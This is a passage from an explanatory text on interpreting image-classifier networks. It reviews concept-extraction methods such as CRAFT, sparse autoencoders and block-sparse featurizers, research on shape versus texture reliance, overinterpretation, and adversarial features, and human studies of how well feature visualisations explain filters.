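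ACE can also miss shortcuts. It discards concepts that appear in only a few images, so it could discard a watermark, and it can't isolate a tint that covers the whole picture. The TCAV score counts how many class scores would rise but not by how much, so a concept that raises every score by a tiny amount gets the maximum of 1.

### CRAFT adds up parts

CRAFT uses ordinary rectangular crops, which need no filling. Many networks are also trained on crops, so these should be closer to their training data than isolated superpixels are. CRAFT selects the images that the network assigns to a class, including those it assigns wrongly, and averages each filter's activation over a crop. It then uses non-negative matrix factorisation to search for the Z and D without negative entries that reproduce A most closely. Concepts can therefore add to each other but not cancel, and one crop can contain several.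 The activations must also be non-negative, as they are after ReLU.

To measure a concept's importance, CRAFT multiplies each column of Z by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and runs the rest of the network on them. The score is the concept's total Sobol index:

```
            average variance of the output when only concept i changes
score i  =  ----------------------------------------------------------
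                 variance of the output when all concepts change
```

Fel and colleagues tested this by removing concepts from the rebuilt activations of more than 100,000 images. The class score fell faster when they removed them in the order of the Sobol ranking than in the order of TCAV's. This comparison tests the ranking, but it reveals little about evidence lost in the factorisation.

The Sobol index includes interactions between concepts, but it can't distinguish a network that needs both wheels of a bicycle from one that needs only one, no matter which. Let a and b be the random multipliers for the two wheels. If the first network's output is a × b and the second's is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), each wheel scores 4/7, or 0.57, in both networks. The scores add up to 1.14 instead of 1, which indicates that the wheels interact but not how.

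In one example, a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". CRAFT attributed this mainly to two concepts, dirt and ski trousers, which often appear in pictures of people shovelling snow or earth. A heat map could highlight the astronaut's legs without suggesting that the network had responded to them as ski trousers.

CRAFT also helped people predict a network's answers on new images in some tasks. By the third session of a test with huskies and wolves, people were right 95.5% of the time with CRAFT and 62.9% without an explanation. But in a test with red foxes and kit foxes, people were right 49.4% of the time with CRAFT and 58.8% without an explanation.

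The user has to choose the number of concepts. Choosing too few may merge the blade and the engine, and choosing too many may split the engine. Even the right number may allow several equally good solutions. For example, if every crop that shows the blade also shows the whole engine, CRAFT could return either "blade" and "engine" or "engine" and "blade with engine", and both pairs would reproduce the activations perfectly.

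Later layers tend to blend concepts of the same class. To separate them, CRAFT can take the 10% of crops where a concept is most present and factorise their activations again in an earlier layer. When people were asked whether a crop fitted better in the resulting smaller group or the original one, they chose the smaller group about 75% of the time.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, used CRAFT to measure how far concepts spread over filters. For a direction d with p weights, they compute

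```
alignment = (√p − (sum of weights) / (length of d)) / (√p − 1)
```

This gives 1 if the direction is a single filter and 0 if all filters have equal weight. In the example with two filters, the car scores 1 and the cat 0.03. Concept directions were more spread out in ResNet-50 than in VGG-16, and people found them easier to recognise than single filters. Comparing the networks only by single filters can therefore make ResNet-50 look less interpretable than it does when judged by its concept directions.

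### Sparse autoencoders

CRAFT finds a few concepts for one class at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large dictionary for all images. It is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns a list of activations x into codes z, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from z. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, uses this version:

```
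z    = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂    = W_dec z + b_dec
loss = mean squared difference between x̂ and x  +  λ × mean of |z|
```

The last term penalises large codes, so most stay at zero. Other versions, called TopK, keep only the k largest codes. In the example with three patterns in two filters, the activations (0.8, 0.6) could mean one cat or a weaker car and horse. The codes add up to 1 for the cat and 1.4 for the car and horse, so the penalty is smaller for the cat. Choosing the cat is right only if cats are common and cars seldom appear with horses.

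Sharma trained an SAE on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern convolutional network that recognised 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The network's last set of activation maps has 768 values at each of 49 positions, and the SAE describes each position using features from a set of 8,192. The SAE's reconstruction retained 99.8% of the variance in the activations, but this figure doesn't measure whether the features make sense.

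Sharma chose eight recognisable features and tested in two ways whether they affected the prediction. The first was to blur the patch where a feature was most active, which tested whether that part of the picture mattered. The second was to set the feature's code to zero and decode the result, which tested the feature itself. The controls were random patches, random features, and activations that the SAE rebuilt with nothing removed, since rebuilding alone can change the class score.

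Sharma concludes that the features are partly interpretable and relevant to the class, but the evidence for a prediction is often spread over several features and places. Some of the eight features were still polysemantic. One responded mainly to rear landing gear and sometimes to engines, and only on Boeing 737s. Someone who named it "landing gear" would wrongly expect it to respond to landing gear on other aircraft.

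Vision transformers provide stronger evidence that SAE features can be better units than neurons. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues kept a limited number of units in each layer and set the rest to their median values. They measured how much of the class score remained, averaged over different numbers of units. In a transformer trained on labelled images, 94.1% remained with SAE features and 61.4% with neurons, compared with 30.2% and 24.9% when the units were chosen at random. The method of choosing units mattered greatly. When they used uncorrected gradients, 74.2% remained with features and only 26.3% with neurons. Replacing units with their medians is also a kind of filling, so the later layers may have received unfamiliar combinations of activations.

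### Different dictionaries from different runs

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different dictionaries because they start from different random weights. Fel and colleagues measured how similar two dictionaries were by matching their entries as closely as possible and averaging the cosine similarity of the matched pairs. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The table gives the results for dictionaries of 2,000 concepts trained on DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3.

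| Method | Stability | Variance in the activations reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| SAE with a penalty on the codes | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4% |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 89.3% |

The two NMF methods are related to CRAFT's factorisation but can handle negative activations. They were stable but reproduced the activations poorly. As a rough guide, Fel and colleagues interpret a stability of about 0.5 as half of the concepts reappearing in a new run and the other half being entirely new. But the average would be the same if every direction had turned by about 57 degrees, and the table doesn't show which happened.

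The archetypal SAE limits where the directions can go. Instead of learning them freely, it builds each one as a weighted average of real activations:

```
D = W C + Λ
```

In this formula each row of D is a concept. C contains 32,000 cluster centres computed from the activations, and each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1. The relaxed version also learns a small correction, Λ, because the centres don't include the most extreme activations. Building the concepts from these centres keeps the dictionary close to activations the network produces, whereas an ordinary SAE can learn a direction that no image would activate.

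The restriction also helped in tests where the correct answer was partly known. Fel and colleagues ran collages of four objects through a ResNet-50 and checked whether some dictionary entry signalled each object's presence. Average accuracy was 96.0% for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 81.5% for the TopK SAE. In dictionaries of about 32,000 entries, the average similarity between each class's final-layer weights and the closest entry was 0.62 for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 0.31 for the TopK SAE. Those weights directly determine the class scores, so similarity to them is better evidence of relevance than stability is.

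A dictionary that comes out the same on every run can still be wrong. In the published pseudocode, every entry starts at one of the cluster centres, so two runs with the same centres also share a starting point, which may explain some of their agreement.

### Concepts that need several directions

All the methods so far assume that a concept is one direction and that only its strength varies. But a curve also has an orientation. A layer could store a curve at angle θ as the two numbers cos θ and sin θ.

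| Angle of the curve | Output of one SAE feature aimed at 0° | Pair of numbers | Length of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 60° | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.87) | 1 |
| 90° | 0 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 180° | 0 | (−1, 0) | 1 |

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs several features to cover the circle, and each looks like a separate concept. A block-sparse featurizer (BSF) learns groups of directions, called blocks, and keeps the few blocks whose codes are longest. A code's length shows how strongly the concept is present, and the values within the code show which variety of the concept it is.

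In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested BSFs on artificial activations made by adding up known lines, circles, spheres and other shapes. On average, a single block reproduced 93% to 97% of a shape's variance, depending on the version of the method, while an SAE reproduced about 53%. The test favours BSFs because the data have exactly the structure that BSFs assume.

On DINOv3, BSFs described the activations in fewer bits than SAEs did, partly because specifying which blocks are active takes fewer bits than specifying individual directions. Specifying 4 of 256 blocks takes about 27 bits, while specifying 12 of 768 separate directions takes about 86. However, larger blocks require transmitting more numbers, and the shortest descriptions used blocks of two to four dimensions.

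Fel and colleagues also gave each block 16 dimensions and measured how many it used by its stable rank, which is the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction. For example, variances of 4, 2 and 2 give a stable rank of 2. The average for DINOv3 levelled off at about three. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun say that this average covers 32,000 concepts. They suggest that it may reflect the three-dimensional world in the pictures, but they don't consider this a final answer.

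The stable rank can understate how many dimensions matter. In Inception-V1, one block responded to curves at every angle, where earlier work had found many separate curve detectors. Its code contained patterns that repeat once (59% of the variance), twice (18%) and three times (12%) per full turn. Each pattern needs two dimensions, or six in total, but the stable rank is only about 3.4 if each pattern's variance is split evenly between its dimensions.

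An independent test by Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, was less favourable. It mixed 128 artificial features, half of them lines and half curved shapes. The best BSF block for each feature reproduced 77% of its variance on average, compared with 36% for the best SAE entry. Grouping the SAE's entries after training raised its average to 65%. When some features tended to appear together, the grouped SAE reached only 59%, while the BSF stayed at 77%.

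Over ten training runs, some curved shapes were sometimes captured by one block and sometimes split between two. Every shape fitted in a single block in at least one run, so none was too complicated for one block. Changing the number of blocks didn't prevent the splitting. Jerpelea and Ananthram then stopped similar blocks from being active together, gradually leaving only one of them active. With this change, the BSF recovered 90% of the shapes well, up from 77%.

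They also trained ordinary BSFs on DINOv3 and CLIP and removed blocks to test whether the matching concepts depended on them. Most concepts were split between several blocks, so the effect appeared only when they removed quite a few together. Removing one block at a time could therefore make a concept look unimportant, just as removing one of several duplicate filters can.

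## Image evidence that networks use and people overlook

Explanation methods that use superpixels, filters or concept directions fix these units before anyone looks at the result. An experimenter can instead change one property of the image, such as its texture or the arrangement of its parts, and see whether the network still classifies it correctly. Such experiments have shown that networks use evidence that a person looking at the same photograph would probably ignore.

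### Small patches in any order

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduces BagNets, networks that can't use the arrangement of an object's parts. BagNets are ResNet-50s with 1×1 filters in place of most of the 3×3 ones, so each value in the last layer depends on an image patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The network computes the evidence for every class from each patch separately, then averages it over all patches.

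Suppose four patches of a photograph show two wheels, a frame and some pavement, and their evidence scores for "bicycle" are 6, 6, 2 and 0. A network that averages these scores gives the photograph 3.5 however the patches are arranged. It would give a picture of four unconnected wheels a 6, which is higher than the score for the actual bicycle.

BagNets were nevertheless accurate. With 33-pixel patches, the correct label was among the network's top five predictions for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With 17-pixel patches, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as for AlexNet.

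The patches that counted most towards "tench", a large fish, often showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. A superpixel map could reveal this by highlighting the hands. But neither the map nor a picture of the filter that responds to fingers would show that the network ignores where the hands are relative to the fish.

Brendel and Bethge also tested whether ordinary networks work in a similar way. They scrambled photographs with an algorithm that preserves local patterns but not the overall layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the scrambled pictures hard to recognise. But the algorithm matches statistics of the network's own activations, which gave VGG-16 an advantage over people.

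In another test, well-separated patches were covered one at a time and then all together. If a network treats patches independently, the separate drops in the class score should add up to the joint drop. For VGG-16, the two nearly matched when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper networks showed stronger interactions between patches, so BagNets model them less well than they model VGG-16.

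Even so, BagNets' maps were good at finding the regions that affect a deeper network's predictions. Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 most important 8×8 patches according to each of several maps and measured ResNet-50's average probability for its original class. That probability fell to 0.26 with a BagNet's map and to 0.38 with the best of four methods that had access to ResNet-50 itself. Some of the drop in this deletion test may come from the masking itself.

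### Elephant skin on a cat

A network that relies on small patches might recognise an animal by its skin and not its outline. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), using pictures in which skin and outline conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images from 16 everyday categories by applying the texture of one object to a photograph of another. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, then a burst of visual noise, and then chose a category.

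When people chose one of the two correct categories, they picked the one that matched the shape 95.9% of the time. AlexNet did so 42.9% of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. These percentages exclude answers that matched neither category, and many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks.

The preference for texture depended on the training data. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures classified by shape 81% of the time. BagNets did badly on the repainted pictures. With 9-pixel patches, their top-five accuracy was 70.0% when trained and tested on ordinary photographs and 10.0% when trained and tested on repainted ones. The figures for an ordinary ResNet-50 were 92.9% and 79.0%.

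A superpixel map of the elephant-skinned cat would probably highlight the animal's body whether the network relied on its skin or its outline. But by default, LIME replaces a superpixel with its average colour, which removes the texture inside it and often leaves its border visible. If the network relies on the outline, its score might not change, and the map would then give the body little weight. A feature visualisation is more useful because it can show wrinkled skin, although the constraints on the image affect how much fine texture appears.

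### Was it texture or local shape?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the cue-conflict test was unfair in three ways. The "texture" also included colour and pieces of outline. It covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more area than the shape. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

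They also object to testing networks with conflicting cues, because a network can follow the more conspicuous cue even if it depends more on the other one in ordinary photographs. They therefore removed one kind of information at a time from 800 photographs and compared 12 networks with 20 people. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a 3×3 or 6×6 grid and shuffling the tiles. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale.

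The table shows the percentage of the original accuracy that remained.

| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Less texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
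| CLIP (transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The 6×6 shuffle reduced performance by far the most, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. Modern training more than doubled the performance ResNet-50 retained, so the weakness is not inherent to the architecture. CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text, came closest to people.

This result can be reconciled with BagNets. Each tile in the 6×6 grid is about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2% of the possible 33-pixel patches lie wholly inside one tile. Shuffling therefore breaks up most of the patches that a BagNet uses, as well as the outlines of small parts. Part of the disagreement is about whether to call a piece of fur with an edge in it "texture" or "local shape". Shuffling also creates artificial edges between tiles, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge, and some modern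 training methods may prepare a network for such edges.

The evidence a network uses also depends on the type of image. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on other collections, the networks for medical images depended most on colour, and those for aerial and satellite images were the most sensitive to texture.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, dispute this account in turn. Shuffling tiles may do more damage than smoothing because it destroys more of the information that distinguishes the categories, whatever the network relies on. They therefore propose a common scale for the damage:

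```
J      = spread between categories / spread within categories
damage = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images)
```

They calculate the spreads from fixed measurements of the pictures, not from the networks they are testing. If J falls from 4 to 3, the damage is 0.25.

Researchers blurred pictures to reduce texture and bent them along a grid to distort shape. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from bending, which suggests they rely more on texture than on shape. Transformers generally lost less accuracy. At one typical setting for each alteration, the convolutional networks kept an average of 68% of their accuracy under blurring and 72% under bending, while the five transformers kept 84% under both.

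Matching the damage is an improvement, but Jiang and colleagues also changed both alterations, and those changes, rather than the matching, may have reversed the conclusion. Blurring also harms shape. On a scale where 1 means intact, Burgert and colleagues found that a typical blur left shape at 0.66, while their own smoothing filter left it at 0.80. Some of the loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture may therefore come from weakened outlines.

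A network's preference for texture in the original cue-conflict images is also hard to interpret if people can't agree on what the texture is. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to identify the shape or texture in these images. Agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

Kim and colleagues also criticise the use of ratios. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape preference as one that identifies 80% and 20%. Their replacement test therefore measures sensitivity to each cue separately. It divides 1 by the correct label's rank among all the network's labels, then averages the results. Ranks of 1, 2 and 100 would give (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.50.

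The new test has 6,000 images from ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on these images, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. Versions of two more recent models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, preferred shape. The exact balance depends on which categories Kim and colleagues chose, so 0.49 doesn't prove that ResNet-50 treats the two cues equally in general.

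Older convolutional networks depended heavily on fine local detail, but better training has brought several newer ones closer to people. The claim that these networks simply rely on texture where people rely on shape therefore no longer holds up well. A superpixel map would not show these differences, because it can highlight a cat's flank but not whether its colour, fur or edge mattered.

### Fifty pixels that look like noise

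In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for the smallest set of pixels that would keep a network confident, and usually found scattered dots that meant nothing to people. They use the term "overinterpretation" for cases where a network classifies an image confidently from pixels that show no recognisable part of the object.

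The method removes pixels by replacing them with the average value over all images. On the small CIFAR-10 photographs, it tries every remaining pixel, removes the one whose loss lowers the network's confidence least, and repeats. It keeps the pixels that last longest. This would take too long on ImageNet, so there the method uses gradients to choose many pixels at once.

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so 5% of it is about 51 pixels. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet20 and of people. Four people classified 100 images from the selected pixels. Human accuracy on full images comes from earlier research.

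| | Full image | Selected 5% | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on full images | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| Network trained on the same kind of picture | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| People | about 94% | 19.2% | not tested |

On ImageNet, an Inception v3 network needed an average of only 9% of the pixels to classify an image with at least 90% confidence. These pixels were often near the border of the photograph. For a pizza they were mostly on the plate and table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

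Carter and colleagues selected the pixels to preserve the network's own prediction, so its accuracy in the first row was bound to stay about the same, but strikingly few pixels were enough. The second row seems to support their interpretation that the selected pixels contain a real pattern that other networks can learn. But the selection used the first network's prediction, so the positions of the selected pixels may reveal the label, just as the outline of a hole can in ROAR.

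The random pixels avoid this problem because their positions don't depend on the label. A network trained on them still reached 50.3% accuracy, five times chance. So a few scattered pixels contain a good deal of information about the class, though much less than the results from the selected subsets suggest.

The selected pixels were also specific to one network. A ResNet18 classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second copy, trained the same way from a different random start, classified them with only 25.8% accuracy. Since the two copies do about equally well on full photographs, one photograph must contain many different sets of pixels that can each produce the right answer. Finding a small set that is enough for the right answer therefore doesn't show that the network ignores the other pixels when it has the whole photograph. The network may also respond differently to a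 few pixels on a blank background than to the same pixels in context.

Superpixel maps show this kind of evidence poorly. If the 51 pixels are spread over most of the superpixels, each superpixel gets part of the credit, and the highlighted ones may look like sensible parts of the object. The sky behind the traffic light is even harder to detect, because LIME's default map scores nearly uniform superpixels close to zero. A feature visualisation that favours smooth shapes would also tend to remove isolated dots.

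Carter and colleagues found two partial remedies for overinterpretation. Averaging the predictions of several networks increased the number of pixels needed for a confident answer. So did randomly removing 20% of the pixels during training and testing. With the second method, ResNet20's accuracy fell slightly on clean images, from 92.5% to 91.0%, but rose from 69.4% to 75.5% on images with added noise, blur and other damage. Training a network to resist adversarial examples did not prevent overinterpretation.

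These experiments used networks from the mid-2010s, so the 5% and 9% figures may not hold for current models. Modern networks do better on shuffled and smoothed images, but a network can tolerate such changes and still classify a few meaningless pixels with confidence.

### Patterns too faint to see

Adversarial examples are pictures altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. They suggest that networks also respond to changes people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these changes often alter patterns that really do predict the label, whereas many researchers had treated the errors as a malfunction.

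They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, the label y is +1 or −1. The definitions are:

```
useful:           average of  y × f(x)  ≥  ρ                        (ρ > 0)
robustly useful:  average of  [lowest y × f(x + δ) over all δ]  ≥  γ   (γ > 0)
```

Here δ is any change small enough to be allowed. A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but such a change can cancel or reverse the prediction.

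The sensor pattern in the imagined ferry network is such a feature. Suppose it changes each of the 150,528 pixel values by 0.004, about one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Nobody would notice this, but adding up the changes so that they don't cancel gives a difference of about 602 between ferry and cargo-ship photographs. If the two kinds are equally common, the scaled feature is +1 for ferries and −1 for cargo ships, so y × f(x) is always 1. Subtracting the pattern from the ferry photographs and adding it to the cargo-ship photographs turns every 1 into −1, again without any visible change.

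Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such features by making a training set that looks mislabelled. They took a photograph, say of a dog, and picked a new label at random, say "cat". They then changed the pixels very slightly until an ordinary network classified the picture as a cat, and stored it under that label, although a person would still plainly see a dog.

A new network trained on these pictures classified ordinary, correctly labeled photographs with good accuracy. The visible content of the training pictures had almost nothing to do with their labels, so the network must have learned from the tiny changes, and what it learned also worked on photographs of real cats.

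In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took a network trained to resist adversarial changes and built pictures that contained mainly the features it used. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way was accurate and fairly resistant. When they built the pictures from an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance. Both results held when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to make the pictures, which makes it less likely that the pictures merely passed on one network's quirks.

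Later papers question parts of this account. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of recognisable things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, the evidence is less alien than it seems, although people would still overlook how much it matters. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these features are really useful, since a useful feature should also help when a network learns in another way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates changes that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this, since their experiments show that non-robust features can cause adversarial examples, but not that they cause all of them.

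A superpixel map would be misleading for a dog picture that has been altered so that the network classifies it as a cat. The map might highlight the dog's face, and that location could be accurate, because some of the altered pixels are there. But a reader would naturally conclude that the network had misclassified the dog's face as a cat's, when the visible face had little to do with the result.

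Feature visualisations could show the faint pattern, but the usual constraints on them are partly meant to remove such patterns. Ilyas and colleagues point out that explanations designed to look meaningful to people can hide features that are predictive for the network. They conclude that making explanations both meaningful and faithful requires changing how people train networks as well as how they explain them.

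### The same segments shown to people and a network

If people and networks use different evidence, an image segment that is enough for one may not be enough for the other. Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Interpretability is in the Eye of the Beholder* by giving people and networks the same segments to classify.

They used 60 photographs, ten from each of six classes. Lighthouses and windmills depend on one object, offices and dining rooms on how several objects go together, and deserts and wheat fields on the scene as a whole. They showed only 5% of each photograph and blacked out the rest, choosing the visible part in four ways:

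- **Gaze:** the places where 25 people in an earlier study had looked longest while classifying the photograph.
- **Drawing:** the areas those people had outlined as most relevant.
- **Grad-CAM:** the areas with the highest values when the activation maps of the network's last convolutional layer are weighted by their contribution to the class and added together.
- **XRAI:** the highest-scoring regions when integrated gradients are combined with segments from Felzenszwalb's method.

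Grad-CAM builds its explanation from filters, while XRAI builds it from regions much like superpixels. Both were used to explain a ResNet-152 trained on 365 kinds of scene.

In the first experiment, 24 people read a class name, saw a segment and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. Wrong names could come from any of the other five classes, so people could often answer by elimination. For example, they could tell that a dark square from an office wasn't a desert, even if it didn't look like an office. In the second experiment, with 24 new people, the wrong name was always the similar class, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse.

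The table gives people's error rates in the second experiment, where guessing would give 50%, and the network's top-five accuracy on the same segments.

| | Gaze | Drawing | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's errors: objects | 4.0% | 4.2% | 15.0% | 7.5% |
| People's errors: indoor scenes | 6.2% | 9.0% | 6.0% | 16.2% |
| People's errors: landscapes | 12.9% | 10.4% | 15.0% | 19.4% |
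| Network correct: objects | 35% | 80% | 30% | 50% |
| Network correct: indoor scenes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Network correct: landscapes | 5% | 15% | 15% | 0% |

The results for people and the network partly matched. Both did worse with Grad-CAM on objects and with XRAI on landscapes. Grad-CAM often showed the bottom of a lighthouse or windmill and left out the top, which distinguishes them. In dining rooms, however, Grad-CAM tended to show the dishes on the table, while XRAI showed chair seats, table legs or a window. People took an average of 1,292 milliseconds to respond to XRAI's indoor segments and 976 milliseconds to respond to Grad-CAM's.

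The participants' opinions followed the same pattern. When 32 of them later rated how well each segment showed its class, on a scale from 1 to 10, they rated XRAI higher than Grad-CAM for objects (8.6 versus 6.7) but lower for indoor scenes (4.5 versus 7.2).

People and the network differed most clearly on the segments that came from people. Participants did about equally well with gaze and drawing segments, but for objects the network recognised 80% of the drawing segments and only 35% of the gaze segments. It also did better with the drawing segments than with either explanation of its own decisions. Müller and colleagues suspect that the network did worse with the gaze segments because they were often scattered blobs with sharp edges. People could ignore the edges and look at what was inside them.

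The second disagreement was over indoor scenes. People usually recognised an office or dining room from 5% of the picture, and the network never did. When Müller and colleagues enlarged the segments, the network improved on indoor scenes and landscapes. XRAI had been the worst method for people on indoor scenes, but it became the best for the network once about 25% of the picture was visible. Top-five accuracy reached 90% when segments covered more than 30% of the picture. Müller and colleagues didn't show people the larger segments, which might have changed people's ranking of the methods too. For objects, the network did worse with larger drawing and XRAI segments, perhaps because these included more than the object.

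These results don't show that the network relies on different parts of an intact photograph than people do. The network classified pictures that were 95% black, and it had not learned to ignore black areas, so missingness bias could account for many of its failures. The tasks also differed, because people checked one suggested name while the network chose among 365 classes. Comparing the kinds of segment with each other is safer than comparing the network's scores with people's, but each percentage for the network comes from only 20 photographs. The gap between 80% and 35% is nine pictures, and the 15% for landscapes is three.

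Participants also saw segments from every photograph four times, and the same ResNet-152 produced the explanations and classified the segments. Müller and colleagues therefore don't claim that the pattern holds for other networks or explanation methods. A newer network that handles missing areas better might do much better on the gaze segments even if it relied on the same evidence.

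## How well people understand pictures of filters

People who study pictures of what activates a filter should be able to predict how it will respond to a new photograph. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, defines an explanation's usefulness as the improvement in such predictions:

```
usefulness = P(correct prediction with the explanation)
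           − P(correct prediction without it)
```

People can sometimes guess well without understanding the filter, so an experiment that leaves out the second term may make the pictures seem more useful than they are.

### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced a forced-choice test that several later studies use. A participant sees nine pictures that activate a filter strongly and nine that activate it weakly, along with two new photographs, one that activates the filter very strongly and one that activates it very weakly. The participant has to pick the photograph that activates the filter strongly, and would be right 50% of the time by guessing. For example, if the strongly activating pictures show a zebra, a barcode and a striped shirt,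 and the new photographs show a zebra crossing and a bowl of soup, the participant should pick the crossing.

Borowski and colleagues tested how well people understood filters in Inception-V1 using synthetic images, made by the method of Olah and colleagues, and ordinary ImageNet photographs. They had intended the photographs as a simple baseline, but people did better with them than with the synthetic images.

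| Pictures shown | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment (10 people) | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment (23 people) | 72% | 91% |
| One strong picture only, second experiment | 64% | 73% |

Participants in the first experiment performed close to chance without any pictures to learn from, so both kinds of picture helped. Photographs also made people more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster on correct answers. Participants who knew about convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't. Filters hand-picked for their clear visualisations were slightly easier than random ones, but the difference was not significant.

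Borowski and colleagues designed the test to get the best possible performance, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to what a user would achieve in practice. The researchers were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, and couldn't explain how the participants had done it.

The photographs had an advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that users mainly want to know how a filter behaves on natural images. That is fair if the aim is only to predict responses, but Olah and colleagues had argued that synthetic images isolate what causes a response. The forced-choice test can't check this claim, because if a filter responds to fur and all the dogs are on lawns, a participant who thinks it responds to grass will still pick the right photograph.

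### Predicting the effect of an occlusion

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a test that can show whether people know that a filter responds to fur rather than grass. They took a photograph that strongly activates a filter and made two copies, each with a 90×90-pixel square covering part of it. They placed the square where it reduced the filter's response most in one copy and least in the other. Participants picked the copy they thought activated the filter more. Someone who believed that the fur filter responds to grass would tend to wrongly pick the copy with the dog covered.

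Each participant saw one kind of reference picture or none, and 50 people took part in each condition.

| Reference pictures | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 68% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred outside the most important patch | 66–67% |

Synthetic images therefore raised people's scores by eight percentage points over seeing the covered photographs alone, but hardly at all over seeing other photographs as well. Two simple rules did nearly as well, each scoring 63%: always choosing the copy that left the main object visible, and always choosing the copy whose square covered the plainer area, such as sky. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores, because the two lead researchers took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the other participants.

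This is good evidence against the claim that optimised images give people a special insight into causes. It is less clear how poorly people understand the images, because a large square may cover fur and grass together, and its flat colour may itself change the response, as it can when software hides a superpixel. People also tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects, so some of their errors came from pairs with nearly equal effects.

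How well participants did also varied a lot from filter to filter. They did well on one that seemed to respond to yellow and black together, but on most filters they were close to chance or just above it.

### Nine networks and less extreme photographs

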